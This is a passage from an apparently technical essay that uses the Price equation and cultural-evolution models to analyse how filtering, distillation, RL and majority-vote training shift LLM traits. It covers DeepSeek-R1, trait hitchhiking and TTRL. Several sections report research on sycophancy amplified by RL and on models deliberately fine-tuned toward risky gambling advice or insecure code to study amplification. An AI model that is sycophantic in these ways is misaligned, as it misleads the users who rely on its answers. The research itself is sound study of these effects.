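Developers often pool outputs from several teachers and apply one filter to the whole pool. Suppose teachers A and B each write 1,000 outputs, of which 80% of A's and 40% of B's are cautious. If the filter accepts 65% of cautious outputs and 40% of the others, it keeps 600 of A's and 500 of B's. A student trained on the filtered pool therefore sees more examples from A than from B, even though the same acceptance rates apply to both teachers. The share of cautious outputs in the pool rises from 0.60 to 0.709, an increase of 0.109. Selection between teachers accounts for 0.018 of this increase, and filtering within each teacher's outputs accounts for 0.091.

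A single filtering rule can contribute to both the selection term and the transmission term at the level of models. The developers could prevent the contribution to selection by fixing how many outputs each teacher supplies after filtering. With equal quotas, the pool's average would be 0.693, and the whole rise would come from filtering within teachers. If a study reports only how many outputs each teacher wrote, and not how many survived, readers can't separate the two contributions.

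Random filtering gives every output the same expected fitness, so it has no systematic effect on the trait, but it can still change the average by chance. If the developers keep 100 of B's outputs at random, their average will typically differ from 0.40 by about 0.05. With 10,000 outputs, it will typically differ by about 0.005. Using expected fitness, as Gardner recommends, moves this sampling error out of the selection term. Random filtering can also change the balance between teachers. If developers keep all of A's outputs and a random half of B's, they select between the teachers without selecting among either teacher's outputs.

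Removing duplicates lowers the fitness of anything the teacher tends to repeat, even though nobody judges what the outputs contain. If ten outputs are identical and the developers keep one, each has a tenth of the chance of survival that a unique output has. Suppose 400 of B's 1,000 outputs are refusals that use 100 distinct wordings, while the other 600 outputs are all different. Removing duplicates leaves 100 refusals among 700 outputs, and average caution falls from 0.40 to 0.14.

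This result again depends on whether the individuals are outputs or distinct texts. If they are distinct texts, B's average was 0.14 from the start, and removing duplicates causes no selection. Counting outputs makes more sense for distillation, because without the filter a student would train on every repetition.

A filter may also change a trait that it doesn't score. Suppose the filter on B's outputs checks only for tidy formatting, and 65% of the cautious outputs are tidy, against 40% of the others. These are the same numbers as before, so caution still rises by 0.12. The covariance is positive when cautious outputs survive more often, whatever the reason.

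Frank (2012) separates the reasons by treating fitness as a sum of effects. If z is caution and y is tidiness, one can fit w = βz·z + βy·y plus an error, which turns the covariance into

Cov(w, z) = βz Var(z) + βy Cov(y, z)

With the tidiness filter, βz is zero, so the entire increase in caution comes from its association with tidiness. This is trait hitchhiking in a single round. The developers could detect it by checking whether cautious and incautious outputs with the same formatting pass the filter equally often. If they later use the filter on another teacher, it might not increase caution, because that teacher's cautious answers might be no tidier than the rest.

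Differences between prompts can produce a similar effect, because a test of correctness keeps more answers to easy prompts than to hard ones. Suppose a teacher writes equal numbers of answers to easy prompts, averaging 1,000 tokens, and to hard prompts, averaging 9,000. If 90% of the answers to easy prompts and 10% of the answers to hard prompts are correct, filtering lowers the average length from 5,000 tokens to 1,800. This can happen even if short and long answers to the same prompt are equally likely to pass the filter.

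It helps to treat each prompt as a group and separate selection between prompts from selection within them. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, notes that the algebra works for any grouping, although most groupings have no useful meaning. Grouping by prompt is useful because the student may learn how long an answer each kind of prompt needs. If developers test the student on the original mixture of prompts, its answers may go back to averaging 5,000 tokens, in which case the learning shift will cancel the apparent selection for short answers. In LLM-jp-4's mathematics set, barely half of the prompts had an answer that survived at low effort, and those prompts were probably easier than average.

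### The DeepSeek-R1 pipeline

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this process the clearest documented recipe for training a reasoning model. The recipe includes two rounds of rejection sampling, and in both, the next model learned from the previous model's outputs but did not inherit its weights.

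DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from its base model, V3-Base, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and the required format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek then had R1-Zero write several answers to each of thousands of prompts, and kept those that were correct and readable. DeepSeek had V3, an instruction-following version of V3-Base, rewrite these answers. The filtering was selection among outputs, but the rewriting was not, because it changed the outputs.

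Fine-tuning V3-Base on these examples produced an intermediate model, Dev1, and reinforcement learning turned Dev1 into Dev2. For the main round of rejection sampling, Dev2 wrote several answers to each reasoning prompt, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones, using fixed rules for some prompts and V3 as a judge for others. DeepSeek also removed reasoning that contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

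This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which DeepSeek added about 200,000 others, on subjects such as writing, factual questions and translation. The full set had 804,745 examples:

| Domain | Examples | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |

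DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on this set to make Dev3. A final stage of reinforcement learning turned Dev3 into the released model, R1. Because Dev3 started from V3-Base, it could learn from Dev2 only through the text, so Dev3 is Dev2's student.

Because Dev2 was the only teacher, the entire difference between Dev2 and Dev3 counts as transmission at the level of models. Dev3 scored 78.1% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, up from Dev2's 74.0%, but its score on C-Eval, a Chinese test of general knowledge, fell from 91.9 to 86.4.

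Separating the filter's effect from the learning shift would require knowing Dev2's success rate on the training prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that it was 74%, the same as on AIME. Because the filter kept only correct answers, it would have raised accuracy to nearly 100%. Dev3's 78.1% would then reflect a change of +26 points from filtering and −22 from learning. In this way, a student can be more accurate than its teacher but much less accurate than the examples it learned from.

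Dev3 also had teachers other than Dev2. Its score on Aider-Polyglot, a test of code editing, rose from 25.6 to 44.8, which DeepSeek credits to the non-reasoning and software-engineering data. The influence of the non-reasoning data depends on whether we count examples or tokens. General examples make up 22% of the set but only about 6% of its tokens, because they are short. Their source therefore has almost four times as much cultural fitness when we count examples as when we count tokens.

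It is also easy to mistake a sibling, a model trained on the same answers, for the parent. DeepSeek took part of Dev3's non-reasoning data from the set it had used to fine-tune V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), an older model, V2.5, had written the non-reasoning answers in that set, and people had checked them. For those answers, V2.5 was the parent, and V3 and Dev3 were siblings. V3 was a parent only where DeepSeek had it write new material, such as the reasoning it added before some of the answers.

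DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, on the same set of about 800,000 examples. Four of the models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Meta's Llama family. Because all six had the same training set, the differences between them must come from their base models, sizes and training settings, not from the filter.

The reasoning examples used to train these students came from Dev2, before the last stage of R1's training, although *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) follows the usual practice of describing the students as having learned from R1's outputs. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, R1 scored 87.6 and Dev2 scored only 55.8. Treating R1 as the ancestor would therefore wrongly count up to 32 points that Dev2 never had as lost in transmission. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes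 how other groups have since built their own sets of mathematics and coding problems with checked reasoning from R1. R1 is the right comparison for students trained on those sets.

### Selection among training recipes

Developers also choose between ways of training a model, which gives a third possible unit of selection. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) treats whole trained models and their lineages as the individuals that evolve, so training within a single run is development, comparable to an organism's growth. A lineage can pass on its training recipe as well as its weights or outputs, and the recipe can have traits of its own.

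Suppose each recipe has a trait α between 0 and 1 and an expected fitness f, which determines how likely developers are to use it again. Dalla Riva proves that

mean α of the selected recipes − mean α of all recipes = Cov(f, α)/mean f

This is the selection term of the Price equation, divided by mean fitness because f is not scaled to average 1. If two equally common recipes have α = 0.2 and α = 0.8, and the second is three times as fit, mean α rises from 0.50 to 0.65. The identity covers only selection, so any changes developers make to a recipe before reusing it need a separate transmission term.

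Dalla Riva tested the idea on very small language models trained on Lisp, a programming language that relies heavily on brackets. The trait α was the share of training code that kept its brackets. The evaluation measured how much better a model predicted correctly bracketed code than code with its brackets shuffled. Models scored about zero (−0.002) at α = 0, 0.46 at α = 0.1, and 0.78 at α = 1. When recipes with better scores were more likely to become parents, mean α rose from 0.47 to 0.89 over 25 generations.

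Selection cannot lower α if raising α, with the rest of the recipe unchanged, never worsens the evaluation result. Dalla Riva warns that this condition can fail, for instance when extra training improves a proxy for the goal but harms performance on the goal. The assumptions also fit small controlled populations better than the commercial market for models.

A filter's strictness could take the place of α. A developer might train students with different filters and reuse the recipe whose student performs best. When recipes are the individuals, strictness is therefore a trait that can spread or disappear.

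Selection at these levels can also conflict. A filter might favour confident answers while the developers abandon recipes that produce overconfident models. Frank (2011) argues that selection within groups gains the advantage over selection between groups as its rounds become relatively more frequent. By analogy, if a developer filters outputs ten times before comparing recipes, each of the ten rounds can increase overconfidence before the comparison can correct it.

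## What repeated selection of outputs does to traits

The tidiness filter raised caution among teacher B's kept outputs through what animal breeders call correlated selection. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, selecting only for tameness, and within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer call such a trait in a language model a hitchhiker, because it changes only through its association with what the reward targets.

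Their other example, the half-metre tail of the male long-tailed widowbird, fits less well. In 1982 Malte Andersson glued extra feathers to some males' tails, and those males had more success in mating. The females were apparently choosing tail length itself, so selection acted on it directly and not through its correlation with another trait.

### Answers as the population

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer take pairs of a prompt and a completion as the members of the population. A pair's fitness, ω, is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If a model gave a certain answer 2% of the time before the step and 3% afterwards, that answer has a fitness of 1.5. With s for the trait score of a pair, the Price equation becomes

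change in mean s = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω Δs)

where Δs is the change in the score of the same text. For a trait of the text itself, Δs is zero. An answer that flatters the user is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it, so only the selection term remains. An internal feature is different. Its score is the activity that a text causes inside the model, and since training alters the model's weights, the same text may cause more or less of that activity than before.

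The transmission term can be zero even if the model didn't learn faithfully. When fitness was defined as an output's chance of passing a filter, a separate learning term measured how far students departed from their examples. Here fitness includes every effect of training on an answer's probability, so those departures count as selection too.

### Tests in reinforcement learning

The simplest test replaced the language model with a table of probabilities for 16 possible answers to each of 512 prompts. Every answer had a hidden quality that determined how often it earned a reward. The researchers gave some answers a trait that did not affect the reward but was more common, or less common, among high-quality answers. Over 2,000 updates, the trait spread when it was more common among high-quality answers and declined when it was less common among them. The population was small enough to calculate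 the covariance exactly, and its running total matched the trait's path, as expected because the Price equation is an identity. Estimates from samples of at least 64 answers per update ended within about 0.005 of the true change.

The next test used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, and arithmetic questions with four options. Except in a control condition, each prompt included a hint from a user, for example that the answer to (36 + 22) × 6 was D. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time during training, depending on the condition. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates.

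Sycophancy was measured on 512 new questions, each with two different wrong hints. The measure is how much more often a model chose a particular wrong option when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested another wrong option. It is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for a model that always copies them. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. The measure ended near zero for models whose training hints had been right 10% or 25% of the time, and for models trained without hints. In every condition, the summed covariances came within 0.033 of the measured change.

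The reward for copying hints can explain this pattern. A guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying hints that are right half the time doubles a guesser's reward, and copying hints that are right a quarter of the time adds nothing. Copying hints therefore earned reward in training, which makes it more like the widowbird's tail than the fox's ears. It could not have earned reward on the test questions, where every hint was wrong. Sycophantic answers to those questions became more likely only because the model carried over a habit from its training questions. The selection term measures which answers became more likely, so it can be positive even where non-sycophantic answers would have earned more reward.

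The last test tracked traits inside Qwen3.5-2B-Base as it learned to solve school-level word problems. The traits were features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. The researchers picked 15: five that were most active in correct answers, five that were most active in wrong ones, and five with almost no relation to correctness. They measured the features at one layer and trained only the layers after it, which forced Δs to be zero. Over 20 updates and three runs, the estimated and measured changes of the ten features related to correctness had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02. Most of the change happened in the first three to five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving after that.

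When the researchers trained all the layers, the average size of the transmission term was 55% of the observed change for features associated with correct answers, and 2% for those associated with wrong ones. For one feature, selection and transmission had opposite signs in all three runs. Between the start and the third update of one run, the model shifted towards texts that activated the feature more, which added 0.097 to the feature's average, but the updated model also responded less to any given text, which subtracted 0.143. The average therefore fell by 0.046 even though selection favoured the feature.

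The close agreement in these experiments shows that a few hundred sampled answers are usually enough to estimate the terms of the Price equation. It isn't evidence for the equation itself, which is an identity. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer describe their method as accounting rather than forecasting, because calculating ω requires the updated model's probabilities.

### From rewards to filtered outputs

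All of this was reinforcement learning, in which one model keeps its weights from step to step and training lowers the probability of poor answers as well as raising that of good ones. Filtered distillation has neither of these features. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how much the two have in common. They prove that when training maximises a reward r but pays a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result changes any behaviour g by

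Cov(g, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

where β sets how hard training pushes towards the reward. For best-of-N sampling the change is

N Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the model's own answers that score no higher than the given one. This is the fitness nF(y)ⁿ⁻¹ of best-of-n filtering inside a covariance. The result for reinforcement learning assumes that training reaches its ideal end point, whereas the one for best-of-N describes the kept answers exactly.

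For a behaviour that an answer either has or lacks, with frequency p, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in average fitness between answers with and without it. A filter therefore has little effect on a behaviour that is nearly absent or nearly universal. For the filter on teacher B's outputs, the covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × (1.3 − 0.8) = 0.12. If only 2% of B's answers had been cautious, the same acceptance rates would have added about 0.012.

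Shapira and colleagues also show that stronger selection can reverse the direction of the change. Sycophantic answers might score worse on average but include a few of the highest-scoring ones, and strong selection gives those few most of the weight. A developer who finds that best-of-4 reduces sycophancy therefore can't assume that best-of-64 will reduce it further.

The covariance also applies to distillation, but estimating it from probability ratios probably won't work there. The ratios become erratic as two models diverge, and a few answers then dominate the average. Between neighbouring updates in the feature experiment, 512 answers carried as much information as 369 to 485 equally weighted ones. Across the first three updates of the run that trained all layers, 512 answers carried only the information of 6 to 12. A teacher and a student with different base models will probably differ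 even more. It is safer to score three sets of text directly: everything the teacher wrote, what the filter kept, and what the student writes.

One case from production involved both routes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins that became noticeable with GPT-5.1. After that model's launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. One reward encouraged a playful style for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward scored outputs with creature words above other outputs for the same task. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. During training, however, goblin mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in outputs written without the Nerdy prompt.

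OpenAI also used outputs from reinforcement learning in later fine-tuning data, and a search of GPT-5.5's data found many examples that mentioned goblins. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. We would expect this if the habit had passed through the text, but OpenAI didn't train one model with those examples and one without, which would prove it. The audit also doesn't establish whether the reward favoured creatures themselves or a playfulness that tended to include them. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, which deals with both possibilities.

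A habit can also become common because it suits many of the training problems. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models that had learned two styles of reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning on different mixtures of two kinds of problem. The share of answers in one style came to match the share of problems that suited it, whether the mixture was 50–50, 75–25 or 90–10, because the models had learned which style to use for each kind of problem. A developer who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that training favoured one style in general.

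### Repetition with and without a judge

Repetition alone doesn't usually strengthen a trait. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or a mystical tone. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on each generation's unfiltered outputs to produce the next generation. The traits mostly held steady or faded. In experiments where the models wrote free-form documents, only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification, defined as a rise of at least 15 points out of 100 by the fourth cycle or later. Amplification was sensitive to small changes in the number of initial examples. The optimistic trait grew with 24 examples but fell almost to zero within six cycles with 26. Where traits did grow, the text tended to become incoherent, and in one case it turned into strings of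 lucky emojis.

With no filter there is no selection among outputs, so any change in these lineages came from learning or chance. Roe and colleagues got different results with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. In each cycle, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. That comparison favours whatever distinguishes the latest model from the original, including the trait. The trait grew reliably when each cycle continued from the previous weights, but mostly didn't when each cycle started afresh.

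Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, had already worked out what a judge does to such a loop in theory. A model generates K outputs, and a user picks one with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the user's reward for that output. The next model trains on the picks. If it learns them perfectly, the probability of output x changes by

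pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) H(x)

where H(x) is K times the chance that x wins against K − 1 other outputs from the same model. H is relative fitness under another name. In each round the average of e^r rises by at least

((K − 1)/K) × Var(e^r)/e^(r\*)

where r\* is the highest reward available. The gain depends on variance, and selection uses the variance up. Suppose half of a model's outputs have e^r = 2 and the other half have e^r = 1, and K is very large. The better half's share goes from 0.50 to 0.67, then 0.80, 0.89 and 0.94, so each gain is smaller than the last. In the end only outputs with the highest reward remain, in the same proportions to one another as at the start.

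The proof requires a model that can represent any distribution and learns it exactly, which in Price's terms means a learning shift of zero. It also requires a reward that never changes and has an upper limit, and an initial model that already produces outputs near that limit. Ferbach and colleagues show that mixing data from a fixed source into every round can keep the model within a set distance of that source if the curated share is small enough, while still raising the reward.

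One of their experiments is an early case of hitchhiking. An image generator was trained repeatedly on its own pictures of ten classes of object, with 2,500 selected from every 50,000. The reward was a classifier's confidence in its own label, whatever the label was. This didn't directly favor any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the classes' shares grew increasingly unequal over the rounds. When the training data included real images, the shares stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose.

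In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) relax the assumptions by switching at random between two rewards. They prove that the model can keep producing outputs favoured by each reward if the two kinds of favoured output don't overlap, all other outputs become less common in each round, and neither reward much favours the other's outputs. If the first reward applies 60% of the time, the outputs it favours end up as about 60% of the total.

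*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), however, reports experiments with the same kind of images in which a limited amount of real data didn't protect a loop against malicious selection. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) consider two models that train on each other's outputs. More human selection for one model can then leave that model less aligned with its users in the long run. A guarantee for a model that learns only from itself therefore doesn't extend to models that learn from each other.

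### Forecasting from the first round

In 2026 a researcher tried to forecast a loop of this kind from measurements taken at its start. The researcher fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to favour either risky gambles or insecure code. In each round the model wrote six candidate answers to every prompt. A judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer, and the two candidates it rated highest became training data. The researcher then measured the trait again on new prompts. The measure for gambling was the share of answers in which the model took the risk. The measure for code was a score from 0 to 1 for how insecure the model's descriptions of its own coding habits were.

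The forecast breaks the selection differential into two parts:

selection differential ≈ spread × agreement

Spread is the standard deviation of the trait among the candidates for a prompt. Agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the trait. Their product follows from the Price equation, because any covariance equals a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. One of these is the spread, and the other depends on how strict the selection is. If scores follow a bell curve, the best two of six lie on average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, which is close enough to 1 to leave out. This factor would be 1.27 if the judge kept only one answer and 0.70 if it kept three, so a loop with a different selection rule would need to include it.

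Suppose that a model gets one prompt about how much of its savings a person should gamble, and that the score is the fraction it recommends:

| Candidate | Riskiness | Judge's score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 | No |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 0.4 | 5 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.6 | 3 | No |
| 5 | 0.7 | 4 | No |
| 6 | 0.9 | 6 | Yes |

The candidates average 0.50, with a spread of 0.265. The agreement is 0.74, so the forecast differential is about 0.20. The kept answers average 0.65, so the actual differential is 0.15. Forecast errors like this are large for a single prompt but partly cancel over many prompts. If the model averages 0.62 after training, the learning shift is −0.03 and the trait has risen by 0.12 in the round.

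Over 367 rounds of the real experiment, the product of spread and agreement accounted for 80% of the variation in the selection differential. The researcher used the average of the kept answers to predict the next value of the trait. Over 340 rounds, this prediction was off by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.128 for predicting no change. The improvement is modest, and because the prediction uses answers the judge has already chosen, it tests only whether training moves a model to the level of its examples.

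The forecast of whole runs is more impressive. It applied the rule repeatedly, holding the spread, the agreement and the make-up of the pool at their first-round values. Its average error for the final value was 0.118, against 0.431 for predicting no change. The error grew slowly, from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead. Predicting no change is a weak baseline in a loop built to move a trait, and extending the first round's trend would have been a stronger one. Even so, the forecast used nothing from later rounds, whereas the method of Soubki, Tan and Cranmer requires the updated model before it can calculate anything. Their method can check any update, including one in which the student departs from its examples, while the forecast works only as long as training keeps bringing the student close to the outputs the judge kept.

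The researcher also added random error for the limited sample of answers, the judge's choices and the training itself. The simulated runs then ended about as far apart as the real ones, and 89% of the real final values fell inside bands meant to contain 80%. The bands were therefore somewhat too wide, even though the researcher had set the size of the errors using data from the same experiment.

Noise does more harm when the same score both decides which candidate to keep and measures the gain. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses loops that keep a change to a system if it appears to help. If a change lowers true performance by 1 point and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 point, the loop accepts the change only when the error is large enough to make it look helpful. In those cases the error averages about 1.53 points, so the change appears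 to improve performance by about half a point. Scoring the kept candidate again on new questions removes this bias.

### Why agreement drifts and runs diverge

Most of the remaining error in the whole-run forecasts came from changes in agreement. A judge's agreement with a trait depends on which candidates the judge is comparing, so it can change, and even switch sign, while the judge's preferences stay the same.

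Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are poor and cautious, 35% are good and risky, and 5% are excellent and cautious. A judge selects among them in proportion to weights of 1, 2 and 3, and the model learns perfectly from the selected answers. The share of risky answers first rises from 35% to 48%, 57% and 59% over three rounds, because most of the competing answers are poor. By then most of the poor answers have gone, and the main competitors are the excellent cautious ones. The risky share falls to 47% by the fifth round and 11% by the tenth. A forecast that assumed the first round's agreement between riskiness and the judge's weights would stay fixed would have predicted a steady rise. Under the assumptions of Ferbach and colleagues, a hitchhiking trait ends at the level it had among the model's very best outputs at the start, and those outputs may be too rare to appear in a small first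 sample.

Chance can determine whether a trait rises or falls during a run. In one set of gambling and coding runs that differed only in their random seeds, the trait rose in some and fell in others. The random draw of candidates in an early round changes what the model writes next, which changes the agreement in the following round. The forecast can't predict this split because it holds agreement fixed.

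A judge whose tastes follow the model would make the split worse. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to users who come to like what they often see. If the model trains only on what these users select, any output that starts with a large enough advantage in both the model's outputs and the users' tastes takes over completely. With enough data from a fixed outside source in every round, the loop reaches the same end state from any starting point.

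The gambling and coding experiment included two attempts to steer a run. In one, the trait had stopped moving because the candidates had become so alike, although the judge still had a preference. Adding answers from the base model restored the spread, and the trait moved again. In the other, the researcher replaced the judge with a rule that always chose the least risky answers, and a run that had climbed almost to the top of the scale reversed direction. Each attempt was a single run, and the five-week project covered only two small model families, two traits and a few rounds. It remains untested whether spread and agreement would predict the course of a loop with a frontier model, or with a student whose base model differs from its teacher's.

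## Majority-vote training as conformist transmission

Rejection sampling needs a test or a judge to choose among a model's outputs. For questions with short answers, developers can instead have the model answer each question several times, treat the most common answer as correct, and train on it. This answer is called a pseudo-label because nobody has checked it.

The nearest equivalent to majority-vote training in human culture is conformist bias in the strict sense. If 60% of a group does A, a newcomer who copies a random member has a 60% chance of doing A, and so will probably join the majority without favouring it. As Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, a conformist adopts A with a probability above 60%.

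### Boyd and Richerson's formula

In Boyd and Richerson's model, a learner observes three random members of a population in which a share p does A. If all three agree, the learner copies them. If two do A, the learner adopts A with probability 2/3 + D/3, and if only one does, with probability 1/3 − D/3. D measures the strength of conformity, from 0 to 1. *Model 5*, an online tutorial on simulating conformity, multiplies each case by its probability and adds them up:

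p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)(2/3 + D/3) + 3p(1 − p)²(1/3 − D/3)

This simplifies to

p′ = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

With D = 0, the frequency of A does not change on average. With D above 0, the last factor makes A more common if its frequency starts above 0.5 and less common if it starts below. The frequency has equilibria at 0, 0.5 and 1, but any small departure from 0.5 grows.

Now let p be the probability that a model answers a certain question correctly, and suppose that only one wrong answer is possible. The model answers three times, and the majority becomes the label. The label is correct if all three answers are correct or exactly two are:

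p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

Setting D = 1 in Boyd and Richerson's formula gives the same expression, so a student that copies the labels perfectly is a fully conformist learner. For smaller values of D, such a student's accuracy is exactly p′ if a share D of the training examples comes from votes and the rest are single random answers.

A majority vote favours correct answers only where they are already common. It raises an accuracy of 0.60 to 0.648 and lowers an accuracy of 0.40 to 0.352. If we treat answers as the individuals, the fitness of a correct answer is the accuracy after the vote divided by the accuracy before it (p′/p), which is 1.08 in the first case and 0.88 in the second.

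Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.60 on 30% of its questions and 0.40 on the other 70%:

| | Before | Majority of three | Majority of five | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of questions | 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 1 |
| 70% of questions | 0.40 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0 |
| All questions | 0.46 | 0.441 | 0.427 | 0.30 |

Training on votes lowers this model's accuracy, and larger votes lower it faster. In the end, the model correctly answers only the questions it initially got right more than half the time. The last column assumes that developers hold many separate votes on each question in every round. With a single vote per question, a perfect student would adopt the winning answer at once and never change it, so average accuracy would stay at about 0.441 after a vote of three.

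Majority voting can lower a model's average accuracy even when that average starts above one half. A model with an accuracy of 0.95 on 40% of its questions and 0.30 on the rest averages 0.56, but after one round of majority voting over three answers it averages 0.527. Conformity can also leave the average unchanged. If half of the questions start at 0.60 and half at 0.40, the average stays at 0.50 in every round while accuracy on the first group moves toward 1 and accuracy on the second moves toward 0.

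### More than two answers

Most questions have many possible wrong answers, so a correct answer can win with far less than half of the vote. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and seven different wrong answers 10% of the time each. In a vote of three, with ties broken at random, the correct answer wins 34.2% of the time. If the wrong answers were all the same, it would win only 21.6% of the time. Voting can therefore raise or lower the same initial accuracy, depending on how the wrong answers are distributed.

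*Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* extends the model of human conformity to more than two variants. Under purely conformist transmission, a variant that starts out most common takes over completely, even if most people began with something else. Voting then helps when the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one.

### Voting without training

The same vote can improve answers without any training. In self-consistency, a method introduced in 2022, a model answers a question several times and the user receives the most common answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard justification: if the answers are independent and each has a more than one-half chance of being correct, the chance that the majority is correct approaches 1 as the number of answers grows.

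If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, a majority vote over five answers is correct 68% of the time. Self-consistency returns the winning answer to the user but leaves the weights unchanged, so the model's next single answer to that question is still correct only 60% of the time, and nothing passes to a next generation. Training on the winning answers shifts the model's single answers toward the result of the vote, and the next vote is taken over those shifted answers.

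### Test-time reinforcement learning

Early methods fine-tuned a model on those of its own responses that agreed with the majority, usually for one round. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned the vote into a reward that changes as the model learns. Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model on the questions of a test without access to their answers:

1. The model writes 64 responses to a question.
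2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and counts the answers.
3. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
4. Each response that matches the label gets a reward of 1, and each of the others gets 0.
5. Training on 32 of the responses raises the probability of the rewarded ones and lowers that of the others.
6. The updated model votes again when the question next comes up, so the label can change.

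Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on two mathematics tests, from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On both, its single answers became more accurate than its majority answers had been at the start. Researchers using earlier methods had treated that initial majority accuracy as an upper limit. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the model slipped from 29.1% to 27.7%.

The gains varied greatly with difficulty. Zuo and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest problems, but only from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. Its average response length on the easiest problems also fell from 2,339 tokens to 624. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to finish an answer cleanly rather than from better mathematics.

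### How training survives wrong labels

On AIME 2024, only 37% of the 7-billion-weight model's initial labels were correct, yet 92% of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues call the reason a "Lucky Hit". Suppose the correct answer is 12 and, of ten responses, two say 15, one says 12 and the other seven each give a different wrong number. The label is 15, so the two responses that say 15 wrongly get a 1 and the correct response wrongly gets a 0. The other seven correctly get a 0, so seven of the ten rewards are correct. Scattered mistakes were common in the experiment, where the model's most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its responses on average.

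The figure of 92% overstates how good the training signal was, because it counts every reward equally. TTRL's training method subtracts the average reward for the question and divides by the standard deviation. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, show that a rewarded response then gets a weight of

√((1 − f)/f)

where f is the share of responses that match the label. In the example, f is 0.2, so each 15 gets a weight of +2 and every other response gets −0.5. The weaker the majority, the harder training pushes towards it. On that question, the strongest push is towards a wrong answer.

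*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a better explanation of why training still works. Models learn from many questions at once, and they all affect the same weights. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question came from that question's own contribution, and the rest came from other questions.

In one test, on the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong for 76 questions. To a first approximation, the update based on votes still raised expected accuracy on 82% of them. Across five models, the average update from votes pointed in the same direction as the average update from true answers, within the margin of error.

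This works because the mistakes differ from question to question, so their effects on the weights mostly cancel. Correct answers have something in common, so their effects add up. When Wilson and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the correct rewards at random, the update kept its direction. It changed direction when they flipped the same share by a rule that applied to every question, targeting the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. A larger batch averages out random errors but not errors that follow a consistent rule.

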